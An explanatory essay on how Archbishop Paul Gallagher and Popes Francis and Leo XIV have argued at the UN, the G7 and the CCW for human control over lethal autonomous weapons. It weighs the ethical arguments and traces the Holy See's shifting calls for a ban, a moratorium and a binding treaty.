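# Archbishop Paul Gallagher's diplomacy and Pope Francis's 2024 messages on AI and peace

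## Gallagher's office and the two papal texts

Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher is the Holy See's Secretary for Relations with States, a post comparable to foreign minister. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has diplomatic relations with states and speaks at the United Nations as an observer. In speeches at UN meetings since 2023, Gallagher has asked governments to agree on rules for artificial intelligence, above all for weapons that choose their own targets.

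Pope Francis, who died in April 2025, dealt with the same subject in two texts for 2024. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 (the Peace Message), he asks for a binding international treaty on AI. In his speech to the G7 summit at Borgo Egnazia, in southern Italy, on 14 June 2024 (the G7 address), he asks political leaders to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents call the lethal kind LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapon systems. In *Archbishop Gallagher*, a Vatican News report on one of his speeches, Lubov (2025) similarly describes them as systems able to identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because the pilot still decides when to fire. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva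 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

### The Holy See among states

Vatican City is a territory, a walled enclave in Rome. The Holy See is the government that the pope heads, and it exchanges ambassadors and speaks at the UN. It maintained diplomatic relations even between 1870 and 1929, when the popes had no state. The resolution behind its present standing at the UN, *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations*, which the General Assembly adopted, lists it as a party to treaties including the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the refugee convention and the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

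The Holy See became a permanent observer at the UN in April 1964 and attended the General Assembly's sessions by invitation for the next forty years. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General*, the Assembly gave it a fixed set of rights on 1 July 2004. UN News' *Resolution expands participation of Holy See in UN* lists among these a right of reply and a place in the general debate, the yearly round of speeches by national leaders. Independent Catholic News' *Holy See role at UN strengthened* adds that the Holy See's delegates may circulate documents and raise points of order, and no longer need permission to join a debate. Gallagher can therefore urge the Assembly to open treaty talks, but he cannot vote on whether to open them because the Holy See has no vote.

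The Holy See's position is stronger under the CCW because it is a party to that convention and the parties decide by consensus, so its delegates have the same standing as the other parties' delegates. In November 2026, the Holy See submitted a position paper at a UN conference in Geneva, as Catholic Culture reported in *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) identifies the forum as the CCW.

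### Who speaks for the Holy See

Gallagher runs the Section for Relations with States in the Vatican's Secretariat of State. Its staff deal with governments, negotiate agreements with them and represent the Holy See at international organisations and conferences. Gallagher was born in Liverpool in 1954, became a priest in 1977 and joined the papal diplomatic service in 1984. He served as nuncio, or papal ambassador, in Burundi, Guatemala and Australia before Francis appointed him to his present post in November 2014. He still holds the post. *Archbishop Gallagher urges nations to rediscover courage to negotiate*, published by Catholic Culture on 5 December 2026, gives him the title in its report on his speech to ministers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

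Several people above and below Gallagher also speak for the Holy See, with differing authority. The pope teaches in his own name. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, is Gallagher's superior and sometimes signs for the pope. For example, a footnote to a 2025 speech by Gallagher, on the website of the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York, cites a message on AI from Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, that Parolin signed.

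Gallagher speaks for the Holy See as an institution. In July 2022 an interviewer asked him whether he had been speaking in the pope's name when he called Russia the aggressor in Ukraine. Gallagher answered that he had spoken in the name of the Holy See, and that the pope had not corrected him so far. His speeches are probably best read as state policy, which the pope can overrule but does not necessarily write.

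Permanent envoys do the routine work at the UN. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia spoke as the envoy in New York at the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2025. Pope Leo made him nuncio in Washington on 7 March 2026, according to Kathpress' *Papst macht Libanesen zum Vatikan-Vertreter bei der UNO*. His successor in New York is Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, whose appointment O’Connell (2026) reported on 25 July in *Pope Leo appoints Lebanese-born archbishop as Permanent Observer to the UN*.

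Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who was undersecretary of Gallagher's section from 2009 to 2013, has spoken for the Holy See in Geneva, where the CCW talks take place. The Catholic Herald (2025) reports one of his statements on autonomous weapons and recalls that an earlier Geneva envoy, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, supported a ban at a UN conference in 2018. The Holy See's diplomats were thus working on the subject well before either of Francis's two texts.

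### The Peace Message

Popes have issued a message for the World Day of Peace every year since 1968. Francis (2023) devoted the 57th, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, to AI. It is dated 8 December 2023, and the Vatican published it on 14 December. Francis addresses Catholics, nations, heads of state and government, the leaders of religions and civil society, and "all the men and women of our time".

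The message has eight parts and discusses weapons in only two paragraphs of one part. Francis begins by describing science as a product of God-given intelligence, and he notes that science has also given people some options that may endanger human survival. In the second part, he argues that artificial intelligence consists of different "forms of intelligence" that imitate particular human functions, rather than a single intelligence. A system's effects on people depend on its design, but also on its owners' aims and the setting in which they use it. He concludes that nobody should simply trust developers to behave well, and he wants stronger bodies to examine the ethical questions and protect the people AI affects.

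The third part deals with machine learning programs that produce fluent but false statements, and with the use of such programs for disinformation and surveillance. In the fourth, more philosophical part, Francis writes that algorithms yield statistical approximations and that something in the world will always escape measurement. He contrasts this "sense of limit" with what he calls the technocratic paradigm, the habit of judging everything by efficiency and control. He then discusses decisions about individual people, such as who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum, and which convicts might reoffend. He also worries about social credit systems, which rank citizens, and about workers whose jobs machines take over.

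The weapons passage comes in the sixth part, under a heading that recalls the biblical image of beating swords into ploughshares. Francis first says that remote-controlled weapons have dulled people's sense of the destruction they cause. He then demands human oversight of autonomous weapons and warns that terrorists could get hold of sophisticated arms. In the same part, he also expresses hope about what AI might do for agriculture, education and culture. The seventh part is about teaching critical thinking in schools and universities, and the eighth contains the request for a treaty.

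Much of Francis's message on peace is about banks, employers and classrooms, because he thinks discrimination, disinformation and the concentration of wealth contribute to conflict. On this view, a government could keep AI out of its armed forces and still use it in ways that make war more likely. Because the message covers so much, the part most useful to an arms negotiator is short and rather general.

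Cardinal Michael Czerny presented the message to journalists on the day it was published. He heads the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department for social questions, which is separate from the Secretariat of State. Campisi reported in *Cardinal Czerny* that three academics joined Czerny: Mathieu Guillermin of the Catholic University of Lyon, the theologian Riccardo Lufrani and Barbara Caputo of the Polytechnic of Turin.

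In *The 2024 Peace Message*, the text of his presentation, Czerny (2023) called AI a "sign of the times", a Catholic term for a new development that the Church has to interpret in the light of the Gospel. He rejected the comparison of AI to a hammer, which does good or harm depending only on its user, because the makers of an AI system build their own values into it. He was blunter about weapons than Francis's message was. "We are most afraid of artificial intelligences for purposes of war," he told the press, because they remove human responsibility from the battlefield.

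### The G7 address

Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, invited Francis to the G7 summit she was hosting. She announced on 26 April 2024 that he would join a session on AI, and the Vatican confirmed it. According to Wooden (2024), Meloni wanted the G7 leaders to hear the ethical thinking behind the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that the Vatican had promoted since 2020 and that leaders of Microsoft, IBM and Cisco had signed. She also spoke of the need for legal mechanisms to keep AI under human control.

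Michigan Public's *Why G7 leaders are turning to a special guest* (2024) noted that no pope had taken part in a G7 summit before. Francis joined an "outreach" session, meaning that leaders from outside the group also attended, including those of India, Brazil and Argentina. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), he landed by helicopter at 12.10 and joined the session at 14.55. His programme also included ten private meetings, among them ones with Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Emmanuel Macron before the session and with Joe Biden and Narendra Modi after it.

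Francis delivered only part of his five-page G7 speech because organisers had set time limits, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), a Catholic News Service report on the US bishops' website. The full text went into the official record, and the Vatican handed out copies. Quotations from the full text may therefore include passages the leaders did not hear.

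The full text builds on the Peace Message. Francis opens with a verse from Exodus that he quotes from the message, and he cites the message again in several later footnotes. He adapts the argument to his new audience, a small group of powerful politicians. He distinguishes a machine's choice among options from a human decision, explains in simple terms how AI works, and ends by defending politics, which he says must create the conditions for using AI well. The passage on weapons is one paragraph long.

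### Gallagher's speeches before and after

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2023 | Gallagher | General debate of the 78th session | UN General Assembly, New York |
| 8 December 2023 (published 14 December) | Pope Francis | Peace Message, for 1 January 2024 | Written message to governments and the public |
| 14 June 2024 | Pope Francis | G7 address | Outreach session of the G7 summit, Borgo Egnazia |
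| 26 February 2025 | Gallagher | High-level segment of the 2025 session | Conference on Disarmament, Geneva |
| 25 September 2025 | Gallagher | Open debate on AI and international peace and security | UN Security Council, New York |

Gallagher gave his first speech in the table eleven weeks before the Vatican published the Peace Message and almost nine months before the G7 summit. *Rebuilding trust and reigniting global solidarity* (Gallagher, 2023) covered many subjects, including Ukraine, Syria, climate change and religious freedom. Its few paragraphs on AI called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, negotiations on a legally binding instrument and a new international organisation for AI. The Associated Press reported the call for a moratorium in *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (Peltz, 2023), which placed Gallagher among a series of speakers at that Assembly who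 had raised concerns about AI.

Gallagher's speech was made public before Francis's message, but the dates do not establish that Francis followed Gallagher's lead. In the same passage of the speech, Gallagher quotes Francis, who had already objected to leaving decisions about a person's life and future to an algorithm. Neither the speech nor the message names its drafters.

The two later speeches differ considerably in how much they discuss AI. The Conference on Disarmament is a Geneva body for negotiating arms treaties, separate from the CCW, and Gallagher complained there in February 2025 that it had been stuck for years. He spoke mainly about nuclear weapons, and in Lubov's account AI comes at the end. Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Holy See* attributes the Holy See's 2026 speech on AI at the same conference to another Vatican official, Monsignor Pacho, rather than Gallagher.

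At the Security Council, by contrast, AI was the only topic. The debate ran over more than one sitting, and the United Nations' record of the resumed meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), lists Gallagher among the speakers for 25 September. Leo was pope by then, and the footnotes in the Holy See Mission's text cite his message and *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, but neither of Francis's two texts.

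No speech, interview or press briefing by Gallagher on AI from 2024 has come to light, nor has any comment by him on the pope's trip to the G7. He may well have said something that nobody published in an accessible form. He was active that year, visiting Vietnam in April and the Philippines in July. The Holy See Press Office does not mention him in its account of the day at Borgo Egnazia, but it names none of the other officials around the pope either, so the omission is weak evidence that he wasn't there.

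The Holy See's statements on autonomous weapons in Geneva that year came from its envoys. Its diplomats still used Francis's wording. In the statement the Catholic Herald reported in June 2025, Balestrero distinguishes a machine's "choice" from a human "decision", as Francis had done at the G7, and calls for international agreements to protect "a space for proper human control", a phrase from the pope's address.

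## Why a machine should not decide to kill

### The shared sentence and its origin

Gallagher told the General Assembly in September 2023 that "it is imperative to ensure adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". Francis used the same words in the sixth part of the Peace Message.

The Holy See's diplomats had been using almost the same sentence for at least two years. Monsignor John Putzer, then chargé d'affaires at the Holy See's mission in Geneva, addressed the Sixth Review Conference of the CCW in December 2021, and the Holy See also made a written submission. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) quotes Putzer's demand for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision over weapon systems". That August, the mission had used the simpler phrase "direct human supervision". It warned that without such supervision,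 swarms of small drones could misidentify their targets (Our Sunday Visitor, 2021).

Putzer defined each adjective. Adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and keeps weapons within international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight. Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the reference point for research, development and use, even where no specific rule exists. He took this idea from the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that gives people some protection in cases no treaty covers. Consistent supervision means that a weapon can never contradict the purpose its human commanders have set. *The Holy See’s Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by the legal scholar Diego Mauri, also uses the Martens Clause to appraise the Holy See's arguments for a ban, and covers both diplomatic statements and Church teaching.

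None of these definitions clearly requires a person to approve each attack. A weapon that reliably kept to its commander's purpose would be under "consistent" supervision even if it picked every target itself. Gallagher and Francis repeated the adjectives without the explanations, so readers have to guess how much human control the two men wanted.

Gallagher kept a version of Putzer's reason and improved it. Putzer had argued that only humans can see the results of their actions and connect cause with effect. That is a weak basis for the demand, since a computer may well predict a bomb's effects better than a soldier. Gallagher spoke instead of judging the ethical impact of an action and assessing one's responsibility for it.

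Francis gave a different reason, which also came from the diplomats. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, the Holy See's envoy in Geneva, told a CCW meeting in May 2014 that human moral reasoning is "more than simply a collection of algorithms", according to Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014). By 2021 the mission had changed this to "more than a complex collection of algorithms", in a statement that Catholic News Agency quotes. The Peace Message has the 2021 wording. The message's phrase "grave ethical concern" also has a precedent in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi* (2013), though the phrase is common.

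Gallagher's speech does not contain the remark about algorithms, so whoever drafted the weapons passage of the Peace Message must have had another source, probably the Geneva papers or a colleague who knew them. But both 2023 texts use "oversight of" where Putzer said "supervision over", so the message's drafters may also have consulted Gallagher's speech, or both texts may follow a paper written between 2021 and 2023. Most likely, the Secretariat of State keeps standing language on the subject and reuses it, as foreign ministries do. The shared wording does not identify a drafter or give any reason to credit Gallagher personally with the idea.

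After December 2023, the Holy See's diplomats began to quote the pope's Peace Message, which had given papal authority to language they had used first. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that Archbishop Balestrero cited the message to the CCW's experts in Geneva in March 2024. The Holy See's *Statement at the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (2024), delivered in New York on 1 April, combined a proposal from the 2021 submission with a quotation from the message in a single sentence.

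### Choosing and deciding

At the G7, Francis distinguished choosing from deciding, which neither Gallagher's speech nor the Peace Message does. A machine, he said, makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, using either well-defined criteria or statistical inferences. A spam filter makes this kind of choice, as does a missile that steers towards the hottest object in view. Human beings can also decide. In the full text from the Holy See Press Office, Francis places this ability "in their hearts" and connects it with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' term for practical wisdom, the skill of seeing what a particular situation requires. Balestrero had hinted at the idea three months earlier in Geneva, when he included deciding among the things machines cannot truly do.

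Francis's conclusion on weapons was that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." On his account, machines can make technical choices but cannot decide anything, so a rule against their deciding to kill would forbid something impossible. By using the word "choose", he forbids the technical choice too. Balestrero was less exact in 2025 when, as the Catholic Herald reports, he said that no machine should ever "make the decision to take a human life".

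Together, the statements of Gallagher and Francis amount to this argument:

1. Killing a person calls for moral judgement.
2. Only human beings can judge morally and bear responsibility for what they do.
3. A machine only chooses among options, from criteria or statistics.
4. Therefore no machine should choose to take a human life.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises. A general could accept them all and reply that he made the moral judgement himself when he sent the weapon out that morning. To rule this out, the argument needs a further premise, that someone must judge each killing with knowledge of its circumstances. Most of the serious disagreement is about that premise.

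The laws of war require moral judgement about killing. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Tomasi argued in 2014 that programmers cannot turn such weighing into a technical matter. The roboticist Ronald Arkin disagreed and proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block the unlawful ones. Tomasi referred to the ethical governor by name and said that even if it worked, it would not be enough, because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the killing.

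The claim that only humans can judge morally and bear responsibility has two parts. The part about responsibility is easier to defend, because a court cannot usefully punish a machine and a machine cannot feel remorse. The part about moral judgement depends on what a machine is. Balestrero told the experts in Geneva that machines are "objects and not subjects". No test of a machine's behaviour could refute this, since a program might give excellent moral advice and still be an object. But governments that don't share the Church's view of the person have little reason to accept it, and the Holy See needs their agreement.

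Francis's claim that machines only choose is true by his definition of deciding. If deciding is something people do in their hearts, machines don't decide, however well they perform. The premise is safe, but by itself it gives the argument little support.

### Can a machine have a new idea?

Later in the G7 address, Francis made the stronger claim that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts" but only rearranges what it finds into an appealing form. He was talking about students who use chatbots to write their papers, and the claim was a reasonable warning to them, but it is wrong as a general statement about AI.

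In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which settled a question from the 1970s about how hard certain formulas are to compute. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains it in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The determinant and the permanent are both sums of products of entries from a square table of numbers, and they differ only in that the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. Computers can find the determinant quickly, but the proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least 2^{Ω((log n)^{4/3})} additions and multiplications, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, has verified the proof.

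This is not an isolated result. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released manuscripts solving 372 open problems in October, although its AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. An AI cannot solve an open problem by repeating a known solution, because nobody has written one down. It is harder to settle whether AI also develops new concepts. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) still believes that P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field, requires new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. He also admits that he failed to foresee AI finding proofs at all, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

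The argument about weapons does not need Francis's claim. A machine can be highly original in mathematics and still be unable to answer for a death. The comparison with mathematics even helps Francis a little, because Lean can check a proof before anyone relies on it, and a failed proof hurts nobody. No program can certify in the same way that an attack justified the deaths it caused, and after the attack it is too late to correct a mistake. The mathematics does undermine any defence of human control that relies on machines being unintelligent. Such a defence would lose force with each new model, so the Holy See would do better to rely on responsibility and dignity.

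### Civilian lives and the commander's responsibility

Machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Arkin argued this in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, and it doesn't take revenge for dead friends. If he is right, more civilians will die under a rule that keeps soldiers in charge.

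Craig Albert, a Catholic who teaches security studies at Augusta University in Georgia, offers a milder version. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) expects AI to help armies identify targets, estimate damage to nearby buildings and notice when civilians have moved close to a target. He concedes that there is not enough evidence that this reduces deaths in practice, and he thinks the wars in Gaza and Iran support the Church's warnings. He also agrees with the popes that machines should not replace people in lethal decisions. He defends AI that informs the person who decides, so most of his case is compatible with the four-step argument above.

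Albert's other worry is that democracies that give up military AI will lose ground to enemies without scruples. Tomasi addressed this concern in 2014, saying that new weapons, from crossbows to drones, have given their inventors only a temporary advantage, and that once large states have built autonomous weapons, others will copy them without much difficulty. This is a good reason for a rule that binds everyone, but it is less useful to a government whose enemies have already refused such a rule.

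The Holy See's main reply to Arkin appeals to dignity and does not depend on error rates. Francis told the G7 that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes. On this view, a machine that kills a man for matching a pattern wrongs him, even if he was a lawful target, because nobody has considered him as a person. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued similarly, in secular terms, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to hand the authority to kill over to an automated process. Tomasi added the practical point that soldiers are naturally reluctant to kill, and that this reluctance sometimes leads to mercy.

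The appeal to dignity identifies a wrong that better sensors would not remove. But it doesn't show that this wrong is worse than additional deaths, since a child killed because a tired soldier panicked had dignity too. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates also never considers its victims as individuals, and few governments think artillery is wrong for that reason. The Holy See is at least consistent here, since Tomasi saw a similar "huge deficit" in remotely piloted drones. Governments that accept artillery and drones would need another reason to treat autonomous weapons differently.

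One reason a machine should not decide to kill may be that no one could be held responsible for the deaths. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who is to blame when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for what neither could predict or control, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that it is wrong to use the weapon if no one can be responsible for the deaths. Tomasi called this lack of responsibility an "accountability vacuum".

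The obvious objection is that the commander can remain responsible. Armies already hold officers responsible for things they did not personally do, and a treaty could make whoever launches an autonomous weapon liable for everything it hits. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller went further in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), arguing that responsibility is not the crucial question and that such weapons are permissible if they distribute the risks of war fairly.

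Making someone liable settles who pays or goes to prison, but not whether anyone judged the attack. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a personal essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that someone may authorise the weapon's deployment, but nobody "holds that death in conscience" when it happens. This argument is convincing for a weapon that roams for hours over a town, because the officer who launched it cannot know whom it will encounter. It is weaker for a weapon that works for two minutes over an empty stretch of sea, where the officer can foresee nearly everything it might do. The kind of responsibility the Holy See wants therefore seems to be a matter of degree, depending on how much the person in charge knew about the attack that actually took place.

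### Three cases

Many warships carry a gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and shoots them down automatically, because a human gunner would be too slow. The gun is an autonomous weapon. So is the land mine, which The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official* describes as the first. Francis's sentence about taking a human life does not apply when the gun works as intended, because its target is a missile, but the gun might mistake a crewed aircraft for one. An officer who switches it on only under threat, knows what is flying nearby and can stop it at once has made most of the relevant judgements in advance. The gun is therefore acceptable, provided the navy keeps to those conditions.

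A drone should not be allowed to search an area and attack people who match a profile, because whoever launches it approves only a category of people, without knowing which of them it will find. The profile might be an adult carrying something shaped like a rifle, which could match a farmer with a tool or a soldier trying to surrender. At the G7, Francis objected to software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, because people can surprise us by their actions and a machine cannot take this into account. His objection applies more strongly to the drone, whose victims, unlike prisoners, cannot appeal.

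Such drones may already be in use. *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, cites a UN report on the conflict in Libya that described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. Without that link, the operator could not have called off an attack. A profile drone that never made a mistake would still fail the Holy See's test, although anyone who judges weapons only by how many innocent people they kill would have to approve of it.

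The hardest case is one in which software compiles a list of targets and an officer approves each one in a few seconds. Because a person gives the final order, this is not an autonomous weapon, but the officer may know nothing about a target except that it is on the list. In Francis's terms, the software has chosen without anyone really deciding. Although he supports military AI, Albert warns that oversight means little when people are "mechanically rubber-stamping approval" under time pressure, and that an officer at the end of the process can hardly detect an error made early on.

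Specialists in military AI have similar doubts. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also rejects the view that a human in the system is automatically a failsafe, and wants armies to prepare their people to work with AI. The list could be acceptable if the officer saw the evidence for each name, had time to question it, and could refuse without penalty. An army that allowed all this would lose much of the speed it bought the software for.

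### Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV restated the standard in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the Vatican released on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is among the highest forms of papal teaching, with more authority than a speech or a World Day of Peace message. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Leo as writing that no one may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and that the decision must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

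Leo again uses three adjectives, but while "adequate, meaningful and consistent" could describe a written procedure, only a person can be self-aware and responsible. He also refers to processes, whereas Gallagher and Francis referred to weapon systems, so his rule covers target lists as well as drones. An officer who approves the names on a list without understanding why they are there is hardly exercising self-aware control.

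Leo's reasoning is close to Francis's. He writes that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person (paragraph 198, quoted by the US bishops' conference, USCCB). He rules out entrusting any "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, which covers more than killing. When he presented the encyclical, he said that AI needs to be "disarmed" and that he had chosen the word deliberately. Arms Control Today's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) quotes his explanation that AI must be freed from ways of thinking that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death".

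Leo is also more sceptical of war itself. He calls the theory of just war, the Church's traditional account of when fighting is permissible, "now outdated", but keeps a right to self-defence in the strictest sense. Albert disagrees, but he also points to passages where Leo demands "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare and speaks of instilling "values and sound judgment" in AI systems as far as possible. The second phrase is hard to reconcile with the claim that only humans can judge, unless Leo means only that machines should behave well. Albert reads the passages as narrowly permitting military AI under strict rules, though he allows that Leo may have wanted states to refrain from developing it.

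## A ban, a moratorium or a treaty on autonomous weapons

### What each text asks for

A government that accepts Leo's standard still has to turn it into a rule, and the Holy See has proposed several kinds. A ban permanently forbids using a weapon, and can also forbid developing, making or owning it. A moratorium is a temporary halt that a government can announce or abandon quickly. A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. It could ban all autonomous weapons, ban some of them, or only set conditions for their use.

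| Date | Speaker or text | Ban | Moratorium | Binding instrument on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Gallagher, General Assembly | No | Yes, during negotiations | Yes |
| December 2023 | Peace Message | No | No | No (asks for a general AI treaty) |
| June 2024 | G7 address | Yes, on use | No | No |
| August 2024 | Balestrero, CCW experts | Quotes Francis's request | Yes | Yes |
| February 2025 | Gallagher, Conference on Disarmament | None reported | None reported | None reported |
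| May 2025 | Holy See Mission, New York | Yes, through the instrument | No | Yes, by 2026 |
| September 2025 | Gallagher, Security Council | No | Yes | Yes |
| February 2026 | Pacho, Conference on Disarmament | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| October 2026 | Pope Leo, appeal before the Geneva talks | Yes, "concrete steps toward" one | None reported | None reported |
| November 2026 | Holy See position paper, CCW | Yes, for some weapons | Yes | Yes |

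In 2023 Gallagher asked for a moratorium on autonomous weapons and an instrument "governing" them. The two requests belong together, since without a moratorium armies might deploy the weapons while diplomats were still discussing the instrument. The Holy See had already pressed for an instrument in December 2021, when, as Zengarini reported, it was disappointed by how little the CCW's expert group had achieved. Gallagher's word "governing" is cautious, because a treaty that regulated the weapons without banning them would fit it.

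The Peace Message demands human oversight of weapons but proposes no ban, moratorium or treaty specifically for them.

At the G7, Francis set a stricter goal than Gallagher's. He called it urgent to "reconsider the development and use" of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". This ban would cover only use, so a government could still build and store the weapons, provided it had reconsidered developing them. He set no date for the ban. He wanted states to start by committing to more human control, but he did not say what legal form this should take, and Gallagher gave a clearer account of how to proceed.

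Francis did not ask the G7 for a moratorium, although some reports say he did. The full text from the Holy See Press Office, which includes the passages he did not read aloud, contains neither the word "moratorium" nor a request for a weapons treaty. The confusion is understandable, because Gallagher had asked for a moratorium nine months earlier and Balestrero asked for one two months later, immediately after quoting the pope.

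The Holy See had called for a ban years earlier. Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) quotes its envoy, Archbishop Jurkovič, urging the CCW's members to make the "courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS". Gallagher's wording in 2023 was milder. He did not explain the difference in his speech, but reluctant governments may be more willing to start talks if the outcome is left open.

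### How the diplomats used the pope's words

Balestrero joined the two requests on 26 August 2024, when he addressed the CCW's expert group in Geneva. Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, first quotes Francis's call for a ban, then states the Holy See's request for "a solid legally binding instrument" and, in the meantime, an immediate moratorium on development and use. This added a procedure for reaching Francis's goal. It also went further than Francis, who had only wanted states to reconsider development, by asking them to halt it.

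Gallagher did not repeat this formula at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2025, at least in Lubov's account. He said, using a sentence from the Peace Message, that fighting by remote control had produced a "cold and detached approach to the immense tragedy of war". He then objected that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. When he made the same objection in September, he cited *Antiqua et Nova*, the 2025 Vatican document on AI, which quotes the Peace Message. He probably took both February passages from *Antiqua et Nova*.

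In May 2025 the Holy See adopted a UN deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Guterres (2025), in *Secretary-General's video message to the informal consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, says that international law should ban machines that can kill without human control, and asks states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. Ten days later, in a statement largely about protecting civilians, the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York supported an instrument "prohibiting" autonomous weapons by the same year, which made the ban and the treaty a single request.

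Gallagher repeated the two-part formula at the Security Council on 25 September 2025. According to the full text in Independent Catholic News' *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI* (2025), he supported an immediate moratorium and an instrument that keeps decisions over life and death "under meaningful human control". He did not use the word "ban", though he said that technology replacing human judgement in such matters crosses "inviolable boundaries". Beyond autonomous weapons, he warned that AI in missile defence and space systems could lead to miscalculation, and that AI in nuclear command and control would add unknown risks to nuclear deterrence, which he already considered morally troubling.

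At the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, according to Nhip Cau Tam Giao, Monsignor Pacho argued that when autonomous weapons do the fighting, the burden of responsibility disappears and states will start wars more readily. He asked for a moratorium on developing and using these weapons.

Pope Leo then repeated Francis's request rather than the diplomats'. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, quotes his appeal of 30 October 2026 encouraging the states about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". On the same occasion, he recalled Francis's speech to the G7 and, like Francis, left the legal drafting to others.

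The Holy See gave more legal detail in its position paper for that meeting, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) dates the paper to 19 November and quotes its complaint that AI has made war "faster and more impersonal" by "reducing victims to data". In the paper, the Holy See asks for a binding agreement, with a moratorium on development until states conclude it. According to InfoVaticana, the agreement would have two tiers, prohibiting systems that select people as targets or that may cause accidental casualties, and regulating the rest.

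Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest is more practical than a total ban. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would be regulated, while a drone that attacks people who match a profile would be illegal. The ICRC (2026) recommended a similar approach in an August working paper for the CCW's experts. It proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, but not a house that soldiers happen to be using.

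Both categories in the Holy See's first tier have problems. Almost any weapon may cause accidental casualties, so negotiators would have to narrow that category a great deal. The category on targeting people may be too narrow for Francis's principle. A drone that selects tanks by itself is targeting machines, but tanks usually have people inside, and the drone's choice kills them. The rules in the second tier would determine whether such a drone is lawful under the Holy See's proposal.

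### Why some states oppose a treaty

The G7 leaders did not take up Francis's call for a ban in 2024. In their communiqué from Borgo Egnazia, they called for responsible military use of AI in line with international law and encouraged more states to endorse a non-binding political declaration that the United States had launched.

The UN General Assembly was more receptive. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold the consultations that Guterres addressed in May 2025. The United States supported both resolutions but, like Russia, voted against the next one in 2025. These large majorities did not start treaty negotiations, because Assembly resolutions of this kind only make recommendations.

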